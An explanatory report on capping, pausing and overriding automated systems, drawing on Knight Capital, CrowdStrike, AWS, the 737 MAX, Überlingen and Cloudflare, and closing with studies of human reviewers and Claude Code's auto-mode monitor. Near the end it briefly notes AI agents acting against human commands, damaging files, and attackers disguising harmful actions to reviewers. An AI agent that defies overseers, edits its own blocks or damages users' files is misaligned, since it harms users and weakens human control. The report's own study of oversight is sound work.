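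A cap on totals limits the damage even when the input is wrong. Knight had position limits for some of its trading groups, but no cap for the whole firm that could block orders. The group limits also ignored orders that Knight had sent but not yet completed. A cap has to count actions in progress and use current figures. At Knight's rate of $2.5 million a second, a cap that relied on position reports 30 seconds late would have let through another $74 million. Caps also have to cover the whole organisation. If 50 playbooks can each lock 20 accounts, together they can lock out a company of 1,000 people without any playbook exceeding its own cap.

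A rate limit restricts how much a system can change in a given time, such as the speed limit Amazon added after its 2025 outage. A rate limit gives people time to react, but it doesn't limit the total number of changes if nobody does. A playbook that can lock 20 accounts an hour could lock 1,200 between 9 p.m. on Friday and 9 a.m. on Monday. Teams should combine a rate limit with a cap on the total.

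Automatic shutdown stops the system when its behaviour looks abnormal. Knight had no automatic shutdown for the router, only for certain strategies of one trading group, which stopped if they breached their profit-and-loss limits. Shutdown doesn't reverse what the system has already done, so Knight would still have had to sell whatever it had bought by then. It also stops useful work along with the harmful, and it may never happen if the trigger depends on the same faulty data as the system.

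Staged release limits how many machines a change can reach before someone has seen it work. Knight installed its new code in stages, but the exchange's programme did not start until 1 August, so the stages gave Knight little chance to see how its servers handled the new orders.

### Limits that stop the wrong thing

The company in the earlier example gets about 110 alerts a day and locks a laptop for each one. Suppose it caps automatic locks at 120 a day. If alerts arrive independently, they would exceed the cap by chance about one day in six, and staff would soon get used to lifting it without looking into the cause. Alerts would exceed a cap of 150 by chance less than once in ten years. Real alerts tend to come in clusters, so the team should set the cap from its own records rather than from this calculation.

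If a software update raises alerts to 1,010 a day, as in the previous section, the cap of 150 trips after about three and a half hours and leaves 860 alerts without an automatic response. If nobody deals with them, the company avoids about $170,000 of wrong locks but should expect to lose about the same amount to the eight or nine real attacks among them. This cap is therefore worthwhile only if somebody responds when it trips by reviewing the alerts or repairing the detector. Knight was in a better position, because stopping the router would have cost it some business but would not have let in an attacker.

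A real emergency can also require more action than the limit allows. If ransomware infects five machines a minute and the system can isolate 20 an hour, it will isolate only one in fifteen infected machines. An attacker who knows the limit could use it up with noisy attacks on 20 unimportant machines, then attack a critical one. Separate limits for ordinary and critical machines would make this harder, as would letting an analyst raise the limit during an attack.

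Limiting which machines or accounts a response can affect is often better than limiting how many. In Enriquez's test, Microsoft Defender disabled all 18 accounts. A cap of 18 would have made no difference, but exempting one emergency account would have left someone able to re-enable the others.

### What the market access rule requires

US brokers already had a legal duty to set limits like these when Knight failed. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010, and most of it took effect in July 2011. It applies to brokers with access to the exchanges, whether they trade for customers or with their own money.

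A broker's controls must be reasonably designed to block orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset credit or capital threshold. They must also block orders that look like mistakes because they duplicate others or exceed set bounds on price or size, individually or over a short period. The broker must keep a written description of its controls and review their effectiveness at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply. The rule requires "appropriate" thresholds but doesn't specify amounts, so a firm can choose a limit that is much too loose.

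Knight's compliance department assessed the firm's controls in 2011 and concluded that they satisfied the rule. The department mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned, or that the monitoring screen could not block an order. In March 2012 the chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply, but did not certify that its controls complied.

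The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty in its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of what the failure cost Knight, so the risk of such a loss already gave the firm a far stronger financial reason to limit its router than the threat of a fine.

### Staged release and the CrowdStrike crash

Security companies have a particular reason to release changes to everyone at once, because attackers won't wait. CrowdStrike's Falcon program runs on customers' computers to detect and block attacks. CrowdStrike released new versions in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But it also sent out small files that defined what Falcon should look for, and these did not go through the same stages.

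On 19 July 2024 one of these files crashed millions of Windows devices, according to The Hacker News (2024). CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that the file used a template with 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. When the program tried to read the 21st value, it read past the end of the list in memory and crashed Windows.

The mismatch had been there since February. CrowdStrike's tests missed it because they put a wildcard, which accepts anything, in the last field, so the program never needed the missing value. Four earlier updates had also worked. An automatic validator passed the new file because it too was designed for a program that supplied 21 values. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says the company relied on its March test, the earlier successes and the validator.

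CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair the ones that had already crashed. The number of Windows installations online did not return to about 99% of its usual level until 29 July. The company has since started releasing these files in stages, first to a small test group and then to progressively larger groups, with a wait at each stage to collect data.

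A small first group would probably have been enough to reveal the fault, because computers crashed soon after loading the file. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of customers' machines first, it could have stopped the release after crashing about 1% of the machines it would otherwise have hit.

Staging works less well against rare faults. If a fault affects a share q of machines, a random test group of n machines will miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. For a fault that affects one machine in 1,000, a group of 100 will miss it about 90% of the time, while a group of 3,000 will miss it about 5% of the time. Choosing varied machines helps if the fault depends on an unusual configuration.

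Waiting between groups also delays protection. With three groups and four hours between them, the last machines receive the update eight hours after the first. That delay hardly matters for a new menu, but it could matter a great deal for a file that detects an attack already under way. CrowdStrike now lets customers choose when and where they receive these updates, so a hospital and a software company could reasonably make different choices.

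### The patching outages of November 2026

Schneier's 2017 essay listed patch management among the areas where automation already worked. Patches still work far more often than not, but several outages in November 2026 showed that they are less predictable than the essay suggests.

The largest of these came from a patch that had not been rushed. Microsoft 365, which includes Outlook email and the Teams chat service, failed at 16:20 UTC on 12 November and remained disrupted for nearly 24 hours, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. In July, Microsoft had installed a Windows fix on the gateway servers that connect users to their email. The fix ran for more than three months without trouble, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). But it made servers with many processor cores freeze under heavy load, and Microsoft's test servers had fewer cores.

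In its final report, Microsoft (2026) said that planned maintenance, a shift of Teams traffic to the same gateways, and peak demand in North America together exposed the defect. That combination was within the normal operating range. Few companies would extend a staged release to three months, and even that would not have been long enough to expose this defect.

An automated response then made the failure worse. As servers froze, the system moved their traffic to healthy ones, which froze in turn. In under two hours, more than 80% had stopped responding. A cap on the extra traffic each server accepted might have kept some running, though some users would have been turned away. Microsoft's usual tools for undoing a change did not help, because the faulty change was months old.

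The evidence for a patching failure is stronger at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, whose internal classified network went down on 17 November. *DNI responds after government's classified internal network went down* (Toropin and Tucker, 2026) reported that the NSA blamed "scheduled routine maintenance". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that systems had failed to restart properly after staff patched flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) reported three days of disruption.

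The case is weaker for the banks. JPMorgan Chase said a software bug had affected its internal hardware systems and delayed transactions. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a newspaper report, based on three unnamed people, that Wall Street executives privately told members of Congress that rushed fixes were to blame. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner also linked the bank outages to botched patches. Neither account identifies the patch or explains how it failed. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the month's outages were connected or resulted from a cyberattack (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*).

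AI tools now find software flaws much faster than people did, so companies have far more to fix. The security firm Qualys counted more than 1,200 vulnerabilities that Microsoft addressed in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). If one fix in 1,000 broke something, 1,200 fixes a month would cause about one breakage a month, while 60 would cause one about every 17 months. So outages could become common even if each fix were as reliable as before. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance said that staff do not always have time to test every update fully, so individual fixes may have become less reliable too.

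Companies cannot simply slow down, because attackers can study a patch to find the flaw it repairs and then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. But some flaws are more urgent than others. The security firm VulnCheck counted 100,000 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in 2026, and attackers were known to have exploited 1,363 of them, about 1.4%. A company could fix those first and release the other patches in longer stages, as long as it moved a flaw to the urgent list when attacks on it began. The company would still be exposed to attacks nobody had yet detected.

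Even an urgent patch can have a short first stage. A team can patch one server of each type, restart it under a normal load and check that it works before touching the rest. This might take an hour, and it would catch many failures of the kind Clayton described.

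## Building controls to stop, override or change a response

An automatic limit contains the damage until somebody arrives. That person then needs a way to change what the system is doing. A team may need any of six controls, including an off switch. The table applies them to the playbook that locks employees' laptops.

| Control | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | There are few actions, and waiting does little harm | The playbook proposes each lock and an analyst confirms it |
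| Pause | The system is doing harm and nobody yet knows why | The playbook makes no new locks |
| Reverse | Staff know what the system did, and the earlier state was sound | Staff undo every lock made since 9 a.m. |
| Narrow the scope | The fault affects a group that staff can identify | The playbook ignores the sales team, who are travelling |
| Change a setting | Staff know which threshold or rule is wrong | The playbook locks a laptop only if two detectors agree |
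| Take over by hand | The system cannot do the job, and somebody has the skill and access to do it | An analyst disables the one stolen account |

Staff who pause a faulty playbook after it has locked 900 laptops still have to unlock them. They need a record of which laptops the playbook locked and on what evidence, because a few may really be under attack. Reversing a change can also do harm if the earlier state was unsafe. When Knight's engineers removed the new code, they spread the fault to all eight servers.

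An approval requirement can be permanent, or an operator who has begun to doubt a playbook can impose one for an hour or two.

Changing a setting can cost much less than stopping a response. In the example where a software update raises false alarms to 1,000 a day, leaving automatic locking on costs about $200,000 a day in wrong locks. Pausing it costs about $198,000 a day because nobody responds to the day's ten attacks. An analyst could instead change the playbook to lock a laptop only if the second detector from the earlier example also fires. That detector fires on half of the attacks and 1% of the false alarms, so the playbook would lock out about five attackers and ten honest employees a day. The wrong locks would cost $2,000 and the five missed attacks $99,000, for a total of about half the loss from either leaving the playbook alone or pausing it. The analyst should check a sample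 before making the change, since the update may have affected the second detector too.

### How Amazon's automation deleted its own addresses

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing to other companies. On 19 and 20 October 2025, a fault in its automation disrupted services in its Northern Virginia region for more than 14 hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* describes the fault and the repair.

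DynamoDB is an AWS database that many customers and many of AWS's own services depend on. Programs find it through DNS, which turns a name into the numeric address of a machine. AWS spreads DynamoDB's traffic over a large fleet of load balancers, which pass each request to a server, so it keeps hundreds of thousands of DNS records for the database. AWS automated the updates to these records because they have to change whenever a load balancer fails or a new one joins.

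One program, the planner, monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a new plan listing which of them should receive traffic and how much. Three other programs, the enactors, put the plans into effect. They run independently in separate groups of data centres so that updates can continue if one of them breaks. On 19 October two enactors interfered with each other:

1. Enactor A picked up a plan and checked that it was newer than the one in use. It then ran into unusual delays and had to keep retrying.
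2. The planner meanwhile produced many newer plans. Enactor B took one of these and quickly applied it everywhere.
3. Enactor A finally reached DynamoDB's main regional address and wrote its old plan over the new one. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start, and the answer was no longer true.
4. Enactor B began its routine clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. It deleted enactor A's plan, which was now in use.
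5. The deletion removed every numeric address for DynamoDB in the region.

Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which program acts first. Enactor A could have avoided it by checking the plan's age and writing the plan in a single step. A rule against deleting the plan in use would also have prevented the damage.

The planner kept working, but the missing plan left the records inconsistent, and no enactor could apply a newer plan. Running three enactors protected AWS against the failure of one machine, but not against this problem, because all three worked on the same records.

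### Repairing it by hand

AWS's engineers then spent more than 14 hours on a series of repairs. All times are US Pacific.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | DynamoDB's addresses disappear |
| 12:38 a.m. | Engineers trace the outage to DNS |
| 1:15 a.m. | Temporary fixes reconnect some internal services and repair key internal tools |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers finish restoring the DNS records |
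| 4:14 a.m. | They throttle new work for the virtual server system and start restarting parts of it |
| 9:36 a.m. | They switch off automatic failover for load balancers |
| 11:23 a.m. | They begin to relax the throttles |
| 1:50 p.m. | The virtual server system is back to normal |
| 2:09 p.m. | They switch automatic failover back on |

The engineers needed 50 minutes to find the cause and another 107 to restore the records. The outage had also broken some of their tools, which they had to repair before they could get much further.

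DynamoDB's recovery then caused a problem in EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers. EC2 keeps a lease on each physical machine, and manager programs renew these leases every few minutes. Renewal depends on DynamoDB, so leases had been running out since 11:48 p.m. When DynamoDB came back at 2:25 a.m., the managers tried to renew them all, but the attempts timed out before the managers could finish.

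Suppose a manager can renew 100 leases a minute and each attempt expires after five minutes. It can clear a queue of 400 before any attempt expires. With a queue of 5,000, it would spend most of its time on attempts that had already expired, each of which would go back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. After trying several remedies, the engineers limited the incoming work and restarted selected managers, which emptied their queues. By 5:28 a.m. every machine had a lease again. The limits caused customers' requests to be refused, and the last limits stayed in place until 1:50 p.m.

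### Switching off one function

New virtual servers now started, but a second backlog delayed their network connections. AWS's load balancers run health checks on each machine and withdraw any that fail. The checks tested the new servers before their connections were ready, so machines failed, passed a few minutes later and failed again. This switching overloaded the checking system. The resulting delays triggered automatic failover, which withdraws a whole zone (a group of data centres) from service, so the load balancers lost capacity that was working.

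At 9:36 a.m. the engineers disabled automatic failover and left the load balancers running. That brought the healthy machines back and ended the connection errors.

Turning failover off was better than the alternatives. Suppose an application runs in three zones, each able to handle 100 requests a second, and customers send 240 a second. If failover wrongly withdraws one zone, the other two can handle only 200, so one request in six fails. If the load balancers are shut down, every request fails. With failover off, all three zones stay in service and can handle every request.

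If a zone had really failed while failover was off, the load balancers would have kept sending it about a third of the traffic. The engineers therefore had good reason to restore failover soon after the cause was gone. They turned it back on 19 minutes after EC2 recovered, by which time failover had been off for 4 hours and 33 minutes.

They were much slower to switch it off, doing so 2 hours and 44 minutes after monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. AWS does not explain the delay, but disabling a safety feature while alarms are going off is an uncomfortable decision, and somebody first has to be confident that the alarms are wrong. A written rule could help, such as "if many machines keep switching between healthy and failed, suspect the health checks".

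Other automation started repairs that it could not finish. Redshift, AWS's service for analysing large amounts of data, automatically replaces servers whose credentials have expired. During the outage it took servers out of use for replacement, but no new ones could start, so customers could not query the affected databases. Engineers stopped the backlog of replacements from growing at 6:45 a.m., but did not finish restoring the databases until 4:05 the next morning.

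Afterwards AWS disabled the planner and the enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition. Stopping them completely made sense because the fault could recur anywhere and AWS now had time to manage without them.

### An override that lasted five seconds

When Amazon's engineers switched failover off, it stayed off until they restored it. Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX had a weaker override. Software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) could push the aircraft's nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing designed it to act in manual flight with the flaps up, when the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) became too high. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time.

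Pilots could stop or reverse MCAS with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, which also move the stabiliser. If the sensor still gave a high reading five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again. A sensor stuck on a high reading could therefore trigger MCAS repeatedly.

Each activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, and the pilot had to undo all of it. If the stabiliser starts 4.6 degrees from its nose-down stop and the pilot restores only 2 degrees after each 2.5-degree movement, it ends each cycle half a degree closer to the stop and hits it during the sixth activation.

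On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew flew to Jakarta in an aircraft whose left sensor read about 21 degrees too high. The crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to work out that the aircraft was trimming itself nose down, and during that time the captain countered MCAS several times with the trim switches. He then disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor with the cutout switches. When he reconnected it, the problem returned almost at once, so he disconnected it again. The crew adjusted the stabiliser with a hand wheel for the rest of the flight and landed safely.

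Another crew took off in the same aircraft the next morning. MCAS activated more than 20 times in about six minutes, and the captain kept countering it. The captain then handed control to the first officer, who had been busy with a checklist, but did not tell him how much trimming the aircraft needed. Over the next minute, four activations drove the nose down for a total of 23 seconds, while the first officer trimmed it up for only 10. The stabiliser went from 5.4 degrees above its stop to 0.3. The first officer pulled on the control column with 103 pounds of force but could not hold the aircraft level. It crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

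The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 used the cutout switches much sooner, about 38 seconds after MCAS first activated. On that flight, on 10 March 2019, the left sensor read up to 59 degrees higher than the right one. The switches cut off the motor, so the next MCAS command had no effect. But MCAS had already moved the stabiliser from 4.6 degrees to 2.1, and the captain had brought it back only to 2.3, so the nose still tended to drop. The switches had also disconnected the pilots' own electric trim.

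The crew pulled on the column for about two and a half minutes with an average force of 94 pounds. The first officer tried the hand wheel and reported that it was not working. The aircraft was flying faster than its maximum operating speed, and air loads on the stabiliser make the wheel harder to turn at high speed. The crew then apparently turned the electric motor back on and trimmed the nose up in two short bursts. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed within half a minute, killing all 157 people on board.

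After the Lion Air crash, the US aviation regulator had ordered a flight manual change that told pilots to leave the motor off for the rest of the flight. The Ethiopian crew broke that instruction when they turned the motor back on, but following it meant giving up electric trim in an aircraft they could barely hold level. Amazon's engineers had been able to disable the faulty function and keep the rest. A switch that disabled only MCAS would have let the pilots use electric trim to bring the nose back up.

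### What the pilots had to recognise

Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted stabiliser movement and deal with it immediately. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, examined that assumption in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). It found that the pilots' responses differed on all three flights and did not match the assumption.

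Boeing had tested pilots in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the faulty sensor that might cause the movement. In the real flights that sensor also made the captain's control column shake, which warns of a stall, and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews had to find the important problem among these warnings, some of which pointed to other checklists. The right checklist was for a runaway stabiliser, which normally moves continuously, but MCAS moved the stabiliser for a few seconds, stopped when the pilot trimmed and then started again.

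The pilots first reacted by pulling back on the column. On earlier 737s, this interrupted an electric nose-down command, but Boeing had designed MCAS so that pulling back did not stop it. The Lion Air captain pulled back within two seconds of the first activation, yet MCAS ran for its full ten seconds.

US regulations let designers rely on pilots to override a failed automatic system, provided that the "initial counteraction" does not require exceptional skill or strength. MCAS could meet that test if a pilot was able to counter a single activation. Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activations, but considered them no worse than a single one because they expected the pilot to fully correct the trim each time.

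How much blame the Ethiopian crew deserves is disputed. *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, summarises the official finding that the crew could not have recovered without a suitable procedure or training. Flightradar24 reports that the Ethiopian investigators named only MCAS as the probable cause, and that their US and French counterparts took the unusual step of publishing separate comments. Even if a better-trained crew would have survived, the 28 October flight shows how little margin there was, because its crew took more than three minutes to find the correct switch.

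Regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months. According to Boeing, the redesigned MCAS acts only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to a faulty reading, and never pushes harder than a pilot can counter with the column.

### When following a person was the mistake

A collision over southern Germany shows why a person should not always make the final decision, although the MAX accidents might suggest otherwise.

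On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger aircraft and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen. Both carried TCAS, a collision warning system that exchanges signals directly between aircraft, so that if one crew gets a command to climb, the other gets a command to descend.

An air traffic controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, its TCAS commanded a climb. One member of the Tupolev's crew said, "It says 'climb'", and another answered that the controller was "guiding us down". They kept descending. The cargo crew also descended, as their TCAS commanded. Eight seconds before the collision, the Tupolev's TCAS called for a faster climb. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* records that all 69 people on the Tupolev and both pilots of the cargo aircraft died.

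The controller had less information than TCAS. He did not know what it had commanded, and the cargo crew told him about their descent only shortly before the collision. But the crews also needed to follow the same rule. Both aircraft descended because the Tupolev crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed TCAS. The Tupolev would have climbed if both crews had followed TCAS, and the cargo aircraft would have stayed level if both had followed only the controller.

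FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that German investigators found the international regulations ambiguous about whether pilots should follow TCAS or the controller, so national regulators and manufacturers had interpreted them differently. The investigators also criticised controller training and safety management at Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic service. According to *case study dhl 611 & bashkirskie avialinii 2937*, on the pilots' website Code7700, pilots trained in the United States already followed TCAS over the controller, and the international rules now match that practice.

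### Deciding who has the last word

A person's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether they should be able to override a system. The override matters only when the two disagree. Let a be the share of cases that the person judges correctly and m the share that the system judges correctly. If there are only two possible answers and the errors are independent, the probability that the person is right in a disagreement is

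q = a(1 − m) / (a(1 − m) + m(1 − a))

If the person is right 90% of the time (a) and the system is right 95% of the time (m), the person is right in only 32% of the cases where they disagree (q). The system is right about twice as often in those cases.

Whether to follow the system or the person also depends on the loss from each error. Let q be the probability that the system is wrong when the two disagree, M the loss from wrongly following the system, and P the loss from wrongly following the person. The expected loss is qM from following the system and (1 − q)P from following the person, so the person should be followed if q is above P/(P + M). Suppose q is between 25% and 50%. If the two losses are equal, the threshold is 50% and the system should be followed. If wrongly following the system is three times as harmful, for example because it would erase a laptop, the threshold falls to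 25% and the person should be followed.

All of this assumes that the person can act in time. When a collision is seconds away, a controller who needs a minute to respond is no help, even if he is right 99% of the time.

The system's accuracy can also change during the incident. MCAS might have been very reliable with a working sensor. But when two sensors differ by 21 degrees, at least one is wrong, and a system that uses one of them with no way to identify the faulty one may be right only half the time. With m at 50%, q rises to 90%. If a pilot keeps countering the same command, that is further evidence that the system's information is faulty.

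This suggests a rule that designers can set in advance. The system should have final authority if a person could not respond before serious harm, or if the system is likely enough to be right when the two disagree. The person should have final authority in every other case, and whenever the system's sensors give conflicting readings or fail their checks.

Under this rule, pilots should follow TCAS over a controller but override MCAS when its sensors conflict. Amazon's engineers were right to overrule the health checks, because they had hours to investigate and good reason to think the checks were wrong. Two pilots with half a minute left can't estimate q, so they and everyone else whose actions affect the outcome have to learn the rule in training.

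The rule can also let the system act first and a person make the final decision. For example, software that detects signs of ransomware can disconnect a server immediately. If an analyst then finds that the alarm was false, they can reconnect the server, and the software should not disconnect it again on the same evidence.

### An emergency switch that caused an outage

Controls are software and can fail like any other software. On 5 December 2025, less than three weeks after the faulty bot scores, Cloudflare caused another outage by turning off a tool it did not need (Cloudflare, 2025).

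Researchers had just disclosed a serious flaw in React, software that many websites use. To help protect its customers, Cloudflare began gradually releasing a change that raised the amount of each web request its firewall could inspect from 128 kilobytes to one megabyte. An internal testing tool could not handle the larger size, so the engineers decided to turn it off with a killswitch, a control for quickly disabling a faulty firewall rule.

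The killswitch sent its command to Cloudflare's whole network within seconds, with no gradual release. The engineers followed the written procedure, and Cloudflare had used the killswitch successfully in earlier incidents, but never on a rule that ran another set of rules. The firewall skipped the rule correctly, but the program failed when it then looked for the results the rule would have produced and found none.

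At 08:47 UTC, a bug that had been in Cloudflare's code for years began causing errors on websites that used an older version of its software with a standard set of firewall rules. These websites accounted for about 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare handled. Automatic alerts led the company to declare an incident at 08:50. Engineers reversed the command at 09:11, and traffic recovered a minute later.

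Cloudflare says the testing tool had no effect on customers' traffic, so the engineers had little reason to hurry and could have turned it off on a few servers first. If they had started with 1% of servers and waited five minutes, the errors would have affected about 0.3% of traffic. The alerts would probably have revealed the errors before the command went any further, though a smaller failure is harder to detect.

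While a team tries out a killswitch, the fault it is meant to stop continues to do harm. If the fault costs $100 a second, a five-minute trial costs $30,000. A team could therefore give its killswitch a gradual mode for ordinary use and an immediate mode for faults that are clearly worse than anything the switch is likely to break. It should also test the switch on every kind of rule before an emergency, including the kinds that nobody expects to disable.

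The outage is a weak reason to remove killswitches. *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), from Surfing Complexity, a blog about how complex systems fail, defends them. It argues that every system eventually behaves unexpectedly, and that people cope better when they have more ways to change it while it runs. Cloudflare decided to keep its controls and make them safer. Two weeks after the outage, Cloudflare (2025) announced a programme, "Code Orange: Fail Small", to stop errors from becoming major outages. It has since said it has finished the work that would have prevented both outages, including safer ways to change settings.

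### What a control needs

A control has to work when the main system is down. Amazon's engineers had to repair their own tools, and some customers could not sign in to the AWS console until 1:25 a.m. Any of those customers whose only stop control was in the console could not have used it. AWS's support site moved to another region during the outage, as designed, but a system that looked up account details returned invalid responses, which blocked customers from opening support cases until 2:40 a.m.

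A team can check for this by listing everything the control depends on, including the login system, the network, DNS and the phone that receives the security code. It should then ask which of these the automated responder could disable, or itself needs to run. If a playbook can lock every administrator's account, the switch that stops the playbook must not require an administrator's account. Cloudflare's plans include "break glass" access, an emergency route that still works when the usual one has failed.

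The automation must not be able to undo a person's intervention. Suppose an analyst unlocks the sales director's account at 9:00 after confirming that she is travelling. Her foreign login still triggers the detector, so the playbook locks her out again at 9:05, and the analyst has the same problem as the MAX pilots. The system should record that a person has judged this evidence and require new evidence before locking the account again. Some AI agents have acted against a human command, so a block on an agent should be placed where the agent has no permission to change it.

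People also need to see what a control has done. The MAX was supposed to warn pilots when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but the warning didn't work on Lion Air's aircraft because the software had tied it to an optional display that the airline hadn't bought. The pilots on 28 October reported the airspeed and altitude warnings to maintenance staff, but not the shaking column or their use of the cutout switches. So the next crew took off without knowing that the aircraft had flown safely only after the previous pilots disconnected part of it.

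For a security playbook, the screen should show whether the system is running, which actions are still in progress and what the last command changed. "Paused" can mislead if 40 queued locks will still go ahead. The screen should also show the state the control leaves behind, such as the 900 laptops still locked. Similarly, when the Ethiopian crew stopped MCAS, the stabiliser stayed almost where MCAS had put it.

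Every change needs a defined scope, so that staff disable only the faulty part. It also needs an owner, who watches for whatever the disabled function would have caught and explains the change to the next shift. The Lion Air captain knew how to keep his aircraft level, but the first officer did not learn this when he took over the controls. A security analyst could record a change like this: "No automatic locks for the sales team. All other teams unchanged. Owner: duty manager. Review at 1 p.m. End when the travel data is correct."

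An expiry stops a temporary change from becoming permanent because everybody forgot about it. Without one, a paused playbook could leave the company with no automatic protection for months. But an expiry that restores the automation without a check can be dangerous. MCAS in effect cancelled the pilots' override after five seconds, while the sensor was still wrong. When the time runs out, the system should show the owner the evidence and prompt them to confirm whether the cause has gone. Amazon's engineers restored failover after they had seen EC2 recover, which is safer than deciding at 9:36 when to restore it, before they knew how long the repairs would take.

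## Checking whether human reviewers catch errors

A person who can stop a harmful response still has to notice that it is harmful. The catch rate is the share of harmful actions that a human or automated reviewer blocks. In recent experiments with AI agents, people's catch rates ranged from about 5% to 60%, so a team that relies on human approval needs to measure its own reviewers' catch rates.

### Automation bias

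Automation bias, or trusting automated output too readily, leads to two kinds of error. A reviewer makes a commission error by following wrong advice, such as confirming that a travelling employee is an intruder because the software labelled her as one. A reviewer makes an omission error by missing a problem that the software did not flag, as when an analyst who looks only at alerts misses a thief whose login raised none.

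The experiment people usually cite for both errors is in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), which compared people doing a simulated flying task with and without a computer's help. Skitka describes the method in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The experimenters told this half that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

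Each student faced 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen, and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six. On average, they guessed that 82% of the aid's instructions were right, when the true figure was 94%, so overrating the aid doesn't explain why they followed its wrong instructions.

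Even so, the aid raised the average score from about 84 correct responses to 89. Students who had it responded correctly to about 11 more of the 88 ordinary events and about six fewer of the 12 on which it failed. It was therefore worth having unless a mistake on one of those 12 did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake. In network defence, such a mistake could easily do that much harm, because an intruder will look for whatever the detector misses.

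These were students working for course credit, but professionals make the same errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulated flight in which pilots received a false warning of an engine fire. Nearly all of them shut down an engine, although they had five other indicators to check and said afterwards that the warning alone was not enough evidence of a fire. Automated help both benefits and biases doctors, as it did the students. According to BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*, AI help raised the accuracy of 40 clinicians reading knee scans from 87.2% to 96.4%, and researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias.

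### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve one action after another gradually stop reading the requests, which is called approval fatigue. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for writing software, originally asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and the company later put the figure at 97%.

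If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of actions, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. What people do to avoid approval requests is better evidence. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the action was approved automatically. In 31, including some of the same 80, the request gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

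Some people who stop approving each action start monitoring the agent instead. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve actions automatically more often than beginners but also interrupt the agent more often. It also warns that attackers may wear reviewers down or give them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions.

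### Anthropic's test of 1,053 reviewers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that directly measured how often human reviewers catch dangerous commands. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked with Claude Code in a test environment and approved or refused its requests. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one request, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

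Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which a separate AI model checks the agent's actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89.0%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, but auto mode's rate did not change.

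Anthropic also reports how the two sets of decisions overlapped, which gives the full table:

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person allowed | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

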